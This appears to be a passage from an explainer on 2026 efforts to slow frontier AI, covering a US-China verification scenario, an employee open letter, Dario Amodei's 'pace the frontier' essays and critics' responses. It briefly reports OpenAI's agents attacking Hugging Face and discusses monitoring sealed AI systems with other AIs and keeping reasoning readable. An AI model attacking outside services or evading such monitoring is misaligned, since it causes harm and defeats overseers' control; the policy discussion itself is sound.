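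That technology would take one or two years to prepare. If nobody starts until AI research is running ten times faster, the field would make 20 years of progress at the old pace during two years of preparation. So the technology has to be ready before the takeoff, even if nobody is sure that anyone will need it.

Once the checks work, the two countries would set a common limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted people and use a vast number of AI systems at that level to work on alignment. Alexander describes this stage as lasting about ten years, although in the scenario people hand over some powers of government to AI around 2040. At first nobody would assume that the systems were aligned. They would work in sealed data centres, monitored by AI systems from other companies and countries. With less pressure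 to race, developers could keep the models' written reasoning readable.

The plan has a deadline because a slowdown carries risks of its own. Arms-control agreements often collapse. Alexander's example is New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026. A country could also train dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The forecasters think such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would keep reducing the hardware needed for a dangerous system, until inspectors could no longer track it.

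Alexander openly presents the scenario as a wish list in which the American government makes only good decisions. But China's agreement is meant to be realistic, partly because an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. Even if that is right, China would have less reason to sign if it caught up.

### The July letter

About three weeks after the scenario appeared, employees of the leading companies asked for the tools that such an agreement would need. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace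 progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

The letter didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

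Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Each company continues because it can gain if a rival slows down and would fall behind if it slowed down alone, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. Verification changes this because a company that can check whether its rivals have slowed down can promise to do the same for as long as they do.

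The government had already shown that it could act fast. According to Nolan, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but they didn't stop a company from using its best model to build the next one, which matters most in a takeoff.

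### "An extra year or two"

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that efforts to reduce risks could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought more powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

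Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. If each correction takes 94 days, as at OpenAI, developers could make three in one year or seven in two. With a 36.5-day cycle, they could make 10 or 20. He expected researchers to learn a lot in that time because current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His argument depends on having capable models to study, so it is stronger than it would have been a few years earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes his explanation of why he hadn't signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He said the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so developers would have had less to study.

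Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check how models are trained as well as how finished models behave. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement that included China. Until then, he wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States.

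Anthropic took the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. But in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China's state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

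Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which provides the extra time in Plans B and C. But as the Chinese reaction shows, they also make an agreement look like a way to keep China behind, and Plan A depends on China agreeing.

### From two years to two weeks

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay that named five elements he thought any effective law should contain. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains that Amodei meant these as a minimum and opposed a broad federal ban on other AI rules. Amodei also announced an experiment as a first small step towards a "speed limit". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

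Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer severely inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level. The six waiting periods would total 84 days, enough for two corrections of 36.5 days each. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

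One merit of the rule is that it covers the use of a new model inside the company. A fixed wait gives evaluators a chance to find a problem before the model influences its successor. Two weeks may be enough for automated audits, but it is too short to test for failures that appear only after days of work and that testers must see many times.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks Amodei badly underestimates the time needed. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the time would probably have to come from an international agreement.

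Mowshowitz questioned the assumption behind Amodei's shorter timetable, arguing that Amodei has to believe careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic could hardly justify staying in the race. This describes Anthropic's incentive well but doesn't show that the belief is false. Amodei's estimate is reasonable if the failures of superhuman systems resemble those that researchers can already study. Lifland's estimate of many years makes more sense if those systems fail in new ways, since lessons from current models would then cover only part of the problem.

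Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether to stop first. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose the benefits of AI. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.
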